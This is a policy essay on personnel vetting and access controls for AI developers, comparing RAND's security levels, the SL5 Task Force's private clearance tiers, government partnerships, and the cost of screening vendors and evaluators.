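In the last row, refusals would prevent more than half of the spying that would otherwise come to light. In the first, they would prevent almost none, and any benefit from the system would come from deterrence, the rules on handling secrets and monitoring people after they start. Since most refusals are about money and most recent spies weren't paid, rejected applicants seem unlikely to be a hundred times as likely to spy as those who are cleared, but they could plausibly be somewhat more likely. To measure the difference, the government would have to clear a random sample of the people it now rejects and wait to see what they did.

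## What would stronger screening for AI development look like?

People who want AI developers to withstand foreign governments usually propose something like security clearances, although nobody has measured how many spies clearances stop. The most detailed plans come from RAND, the research organisation that devised the SL1 to SL5 scale, and from the SL5 Task Force, which has drafted a private version of the clearance system. Neither group expects vetting alone to be enough, and both combine it with strict limits on what each person can access.

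### RAND's five levels

RAND published the scale in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer's level depends on the most capable attacker it could probably withstand.

Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from weights to methods, such as a recipe for training a model with less computing power. A company can keep weights, which are files, on a few guarded servers, but methods are also in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Someone can pass on a good method in a short conversation, which no software can block, so protecting methods depends more on the people who know them.

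| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main staff measures added to protect methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | none |
| 2 | professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | security training, an exit procedure for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | screening of new hires in relevant jobs, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
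| 4 | most operations by leading state agencies | reporting of relationships, approval of foreign travel, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure rooms |
| 5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a government clearance or equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Each level includes everything below it, and the right-hand column leaves out whatever RAND had already asked for to protect weights.

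Level 3 screening is a background check through a commercial or government service, for jobs such as research and security. Level 3 is also supposed to stop disgruntled employees, but most grievances start after hiring, so this would depend mostly on the spot checks and monitoring. Compulsory holidays, at level 4, have a similar purpose. Somebody else does the job for two weeks and may notice what the usual person has been hiding.

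At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider that a government may already have placed someone inside the company. They consider such people hard to detect and call even level 5's clearances an imperfect defence. Their main safeguard is to divide the company's secrets into compartments, so that a planted employee learns only one part.

They illustrate compartments with an imaginary Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, the other team's leader gives her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and software raises an alert because the two teams have never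 exchanged material. If Dr. Chen were a spy, she would learn a few facts about data but would not get the recipe.

All of this rests on expert opinion rather than testing. RAND consulted 20 specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and the rest in writing, and interviewed eight experts. They agreed that insiders and human spying were among the greatest risks to methods, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the burden on research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require and leave the choice to the company.

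### A private version of a clearance

The SL5 Task Force is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. It wants AI developers to be in a position by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March. The threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though the acknowledgements don't imply that they endorse the draft.

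Its personnel rules are based on five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Each job is assigned a Sensitivity Level, whereas RAND's levels describe a whole organisation. A developer at SL5 would therefore have people in all five tiers, from ordinary office staff at SenL-1 to the custodians of model weights at SenL-5.

| Tier | Vetting | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | disclosure form | confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
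| SenL-3 | disclosure form | report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | form, plus interviews with the worker and referees | give notice of travel, follow two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | form, plus interviews with the worker and referees | follow special rules for custodians, accept restrictions after leaving |

The form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for government clearances. A company would compare the answers with whatever sources it can lawfully use. Everyone fills in the form, even at SenL-1. That seems excessive for a job with no access to anything secret, since the original asks about debts, drug use and mental health. The company would also have to protect the answers from theft, because a foreign intelligence service would find them very useful for choosing whom to approach.

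The company would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also when they move to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up a concern. Nuclear plants repeat criminal and credit checks only every three to five years. If a motive can appear at any time, the next screening is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half at SenL-5, which leaves time for a theft. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for about a year, so even on the 13-month cycle he might not have been rescreened until he had nearly finished. A freelancer on a three-month project would never be rescreened unless the vendor counted the next project as a new job.

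The duty to report foreign contacts, which starts at SenL-3, should help with honest people who don't realise that someone is cultivating them. It won't help much with people who have something to hide, such as Benjamin Bishop, who reported his girlfriend as a man.

Only SenL-5 holders may go unescorted into the rooms where people can reach protected models, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 employees, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and somebody must log what they do. This rule is sensible for a technician who comes to replace a broken machine. The escort watches the work, so the developer doesn't have to find out whether the technician is trustworthy.

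### Would private vetting be good enough?

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is adequate. They call their screening tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they write that private vetting is "inherently limited" and list its adequacy first among their open questions. Developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation. Because private vetting is limited, Thiergart and colleagues also want two people to approve any operation on the most sensitive weights, so that one bad hire can't act alone.

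The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the web version of the standard in June, and its *Personnel Screening* page now describes two routes to the same goal. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates people and decides whether to trust them. The other is SenL, which a developer can run alone, though it would work much better with information from the government. The task force considers the partnership stronger and still treats vetting at the highest tiers as a subject for research.

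A private company lacks some of the tools that make a government security clearance effective. It can't search intelligence records, so it wouldn't know if an applicant's business partner worked for a foreign intelligence service. An applicant who lies on the company's form may lose the job, whereas lying on the government's form can lead to prison. State laws on background reports and employee monitoring also restrict what the company can do, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure how much of their monitoring California and Illinois would allow.

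These disadvantages are real but easy to exaggerate. The government had all these tools when it cleared Snowden and Montes. It denies clearances mostly over applicants' finances, which a company can also investigate to some extent. The biggest advantage of government help would probably be access to intelligence records. A company might get much of that benefit from a name check against those records, without the months of investigation a full clearance takes.

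### Help from the government

Gekker and colleagues want the government and AI companies to develop vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts helped them rank what the field should do. The resulting agenda includes vetting, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important priorities. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft first and better sharing of incident reports and threat intelligence second.

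Some of the paper's contributors have a financial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and security audits to AI developers, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They declare these interests, and RAND told its independent reviewers to look for bias. The conflict is most serious for the red-teaming and auditing proposals. It is less serious for vetting, because Irregular doesn't list vetting among its services and its own evaluators might have to undergo it. However, an established firm could still gain if the cost of vetting kept smaller competitors out.

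The American government has since offered some help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs several departments and the NSA to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence and joint red-teaming. The memorandum also counts labelling systems as part of the AI technology to be secured, so agencies could in principle help vet data vendors' staff.

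But "may" means the agencies don't have to offer any vetting, and companies can decline it. The memorandum doesn't explain what the vetting would involve, which jobs it would cover or whether a person who failed could appeal. The deadline passed in October 2026 at the latest, and it is unclear whether any company has received such help.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's original scale, makes a more ambitious proposal for a national programme to reach SL5. Personnel security is one of the programme's five parts, alongside hardware, software, facilities and work that cuts across them. Such a programme could pay for measures that no single company would buy for itself.

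Unlike private vetting, government vetting would also give officials influence over who may work on the most capable models, including critics of the government's own use of AI. Any such scheme for AI should offer the right of appeal that defence contractors have. Otherwise an engineer could lose a career because an intelligence file included information about someone with a similar name.

### What companies have started to do

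AI companies have been hiring people who know how spies work. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that leading AI firms have only recently begun to advertise counter-intelligence jobs openly, mostly with salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. In November 2026, OpenAI was looking for an investigator with counter-intelligence skills. Anthropic has put a former deputy director of the CIA on an advisory council.

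An OpenAI executive also reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security systems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Employees had been warning managers about weak controls since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and governments.

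None of this shows that anyone has adopted SenL or a private SF-86. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology judges that current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5, and expects that, without a change of course, AI will automate AI research before developers reach that level.

### Limiting what each person can do

A developer can reduce the harm from a bad hire without knowing who the bad hire is. It can start by granting access to each model separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe systems that check a person's role, project, location and device before letting them in. An evaluator assigned to one model could open only that model, even if they guessed where the others were. The restriction must apply to every route to the model, including the API keys that programs use. API keys were where it failed in the Mythos Preview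 incident.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may also reveal secrets to people who couldn't open the underlying files. Prosecutors allege something similar at OpenAI. They accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, of using a staff AI tool to research executives' travel. An assistant should therefore be able to read only what its user is allowed to read.

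Permissions can also expire, as Anthropic's already do for model weights. For vendor staff, a fixed expiry date protects the developer even when the vendor doesn't report that someone has left. For example, a freelancer's account could close after 30 days unless somebody renews it. Experts in RAND's exercise thought that even amateurs could exploit the risks that former employees leave behind.

Two-person approval works best when software enforces it. One method splits a secret key among several people, a minimum number of whom must combine their parts to unlock the weights. Under the SL5 draft, at least one of the people approving an operation on the weights must hold SenL-5. Developers can make collusion harder by changing who is paired with whom.

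Logs help investigators find out what happened, and people who know about them may behave better, but logs alone don't prevent misuse. Software can learn what each account normally does and flag departures from it. This works better for engineers with regular habits than for red-teamers, whose job involves unusual activity, or new freelancers, whose accounts have no history to compare against.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest giving people slightly different copies of a sensitive document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. A data vendor could do this quite cheaply with its instructions to labellers, though it wouldn't stop anyone from describing the instructions in their own words.

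### Fewer people or better screening?

We can also use the earlier calculation for 1,000 people with access to compare screening with giving fewer people access. Suppose again that each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing access, and suppose also that good screening halves that chance. The table uses the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to find the chance of at least one case of misuse, where p is each person's chance and n is the number of people.

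| | 1,000 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 63% | 9.5% |
| Screening that halves each person's risk | 39% | 4.9% |

Reducing the number of people with access and screening those who remain works best. Comparing the two measures this way is a little unfair to screening, though, because it sets a tenfold cut in people against a twofold cut in each person's risk. When each person's risk, p, is small, the result depends almost entirely on n times p, the expected number of people who misuse their access. Halving the number of people with access, n, would therefore do about as much good as halving p.

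A developer can probably reduce the number of people with access further than it can reduce the risk each person poses. To lower risk as much as cutting the access list to 100 people would, screening would have to remove nine tenths of each person's risk, and nothing in the evidence on background checks or clearances suggests that it can. Many access lists are long because nobody has tried to shorten them, and removing someone who never uses their access has almost no downside.

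A short list also makes careful vetting affordable. A developer with $500,000 could spend $500 checking each of 1,000 people or $5,000 checking each of 100. The larger amount would pay for interviews.

Separate permissions limit what each dishonest person can take, but don't reduce the number of dishonest people. Suppose 1,000 people work on ten models, 100 on each, and nobody can open another team's model. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 misuses their access is still 63 percent, but the chance that any given model is affected is 9.5 percent.

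Two-person approval also becomes stronger when fewer people have access. With no screening, a group of 1,000 has about a 26 percent chance of containing at least two people who would misuse their access. In a group of 100, the chance is about 0.5 percent, and the two would still have to find each other. Both points assume that the two arrive independently, but a government that has already placed one person would have good reason to place another.

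The calculation is most misleading for organised attackers. It is right only if people with bad intentions are spread evenly across the workforce, so that cutting nine jobs in ten from the list removes nine tenths of them. A foreign service that wants a particular model will direct its applicant to one of the remaining 100 jobs. Having fewer vacancies to target helps the developer, but the people in those jobs may be riskier than average. This is the strongest reason for a developer that has shortened its list to spend the savings on vetting.

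### Can the rules work for vendor staff?

The plans are mostly designed for a developer's own employees. Thiergart and colleagues would assign a Sensitivity Level to outside developers' staff and require main contractors to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. They don't explain which level a labeller or a freelance physician would be assigned.

The access and risk matrix by Hurel and colleagues is a reasonable starting point, although they designed it for evaluators. It compares six types of access with seven categories of risk, including stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The table below takes each group's highest rating for theft, rebuilding, tampering and accidental exposure. The screening in the last column is a judgement about what is proportionate, not their recommendation.

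| Outside worker | Highest rating | Screening that seems proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller or evaluator who sees only prompts and outputs | medium | identity proofing and a standard check |
| Evaluator who can read the weights | high | interviews as at SenL-4, with the work done on the developer's premises |
| Agency engineer who can change the model or its code | high | the same as an employee in that job |
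| Technician who maintains the machines | medium | a standard check, and an escort near the weights |

An evaluator who tests a model that has no safeguards deserves more scrutiny than the first row suggests, because they could misuse the model with prompts alone.

The cost of interviewing workers depends on how many are screened. If interviewing one worker and a few referees, and writing up the results, takes ten hours, then screening the 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 investigators working for a year. At $200,000 each, the bottom of the range for counter-intelligence staff, they would cost $56 million, and much of that would have to be spent again at the next screening. Screening 300 workers in the most sensitive jobs would take fewer than two investigators working for a year.

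Vendors have little reason to spend this money, so it would be better for the developer to pay for checks on the few hundred people and choose the investigators itself. The developer would then have to accept the legal risk of looking like the workers' employer. Gekker and colleagues favour public investment in security that companies can't justify commercially. That could cover some of the cost, but taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay for checks on a rich company's suppliers.

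More money won't solve the problem of screening freelancers abroad, because a company can check a private SF-86 only against records it may lawfully see, and some countries have few of those. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-Americans and foreign offices among their unanswered questions. The American government could search its own intelligence files for a chemist in Nairobi, but it would need Kenya's help to learn much about an ordinary person's life there.

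At the highest levels, the proposals avoid this problem by excluding such people. RAND's level 5 limits the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, such as Americans with security clearances, and forbids remote work on those methods. Even at level 4, staff may work only from a few approved offices. A freelancer working from home would fail these rules whatever the background check found. The escort rule doesn't help either, because nobody can escort a remote worker.

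The SL5 draft puts the most capable models on a network with no connection to the outside world. This would be a serious problem for the way developers train models now, because labellers working remotely couldn't try such a model. The developer could send them selected answers to judge, but Thiergart and colleagues say a protected model's outputs also need protection, since a rival could train another model on them. A developer could instead bring a small group of labellers into its own buildings, use its own staff, or rely more on AI to judge the answers.

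The draft proposes checking the data that comes back as well as the workers who produce it. Outside data would wait in a separate area while software looked for poisoned examples, and people would review anything suspicious. This is attractive for labelling because it works the same way wherever the labeller lives. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods still fail against sophisticated attackers, so a developer would also want several people to label important examples independently.

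### Would strict rules shut out independent evaluators?

Outside evaluators need close access to a model because they are supposed to find what its developer missed. Hurel and colleagues worry that developers already restrict access for security reasons, which leaves some evaluators without the information they need. Stricter vetting could make this worse, because a university researcher with a three-month grant probably can't go through interviews and wait for the results the way staff at a large firm such as Irregular can.

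The escort rule would let some evaluators in without full vetting. If five evaluators spent two weeks in a protected room, at least two SenL-5 employees would have to be there with them, which would take about 160 working hours. A developer could spare that time for an important test before a release, but supporting dozens of small research projects this way would be much harder. An evaluator also may not want the developer's staff watching every experiment.

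Some of the rules for employees would also damage an evaluator's independence. RAND's level 4 includes a review of publications that touch on sensitive methods. If the developer carries out that review, it can remove embarrassing results from an evaluator's report as well as real secrets. SenL-3 limits second jobs, but evaluation firms usually work for several competing developers. A developer that decides who passes its vetting could also reject a critic and cite security as the reason.

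Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be available when a developer needs it, with each developer deciding which of its models are dangerous enough to require it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can protect some assets more strictly than others. An evaluator could therefore have fairly free access to most models and face the strict rules only for a few, though those few are the ones that most need outside evaluation.

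Hurel and colleagues propose a better approach, matching the controls to the access. An evaluator would get only the access a particular test requires, for a limited time, under tiers that all developers define in the same way. They also divide responsibility for the controls between developers and evaluators, so that a small evaluator doesn't have to provide them all. Google supported the project and experts from leading developers took part, which makes developers more likely to accept the proposal, though it is perhaps also less likely to require much of them.

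Shared tiers would still leave open the question of who does the vetting. A body independent of the developers could vet evaluators once, let every developer rely on the result, and hear appeals from people it refused. Nuclear operators already share their decisions about workers in a similar way. Developers might object to admitting someone they hadn't chosen, but they could still limit what that person's account can access.

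Government institutes can also do some of this work, since they can vet their own staff with tools that no company has. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. But the institute can't replace evaluators who are independent of both governments and developers, especially when the government is a customer for the model.
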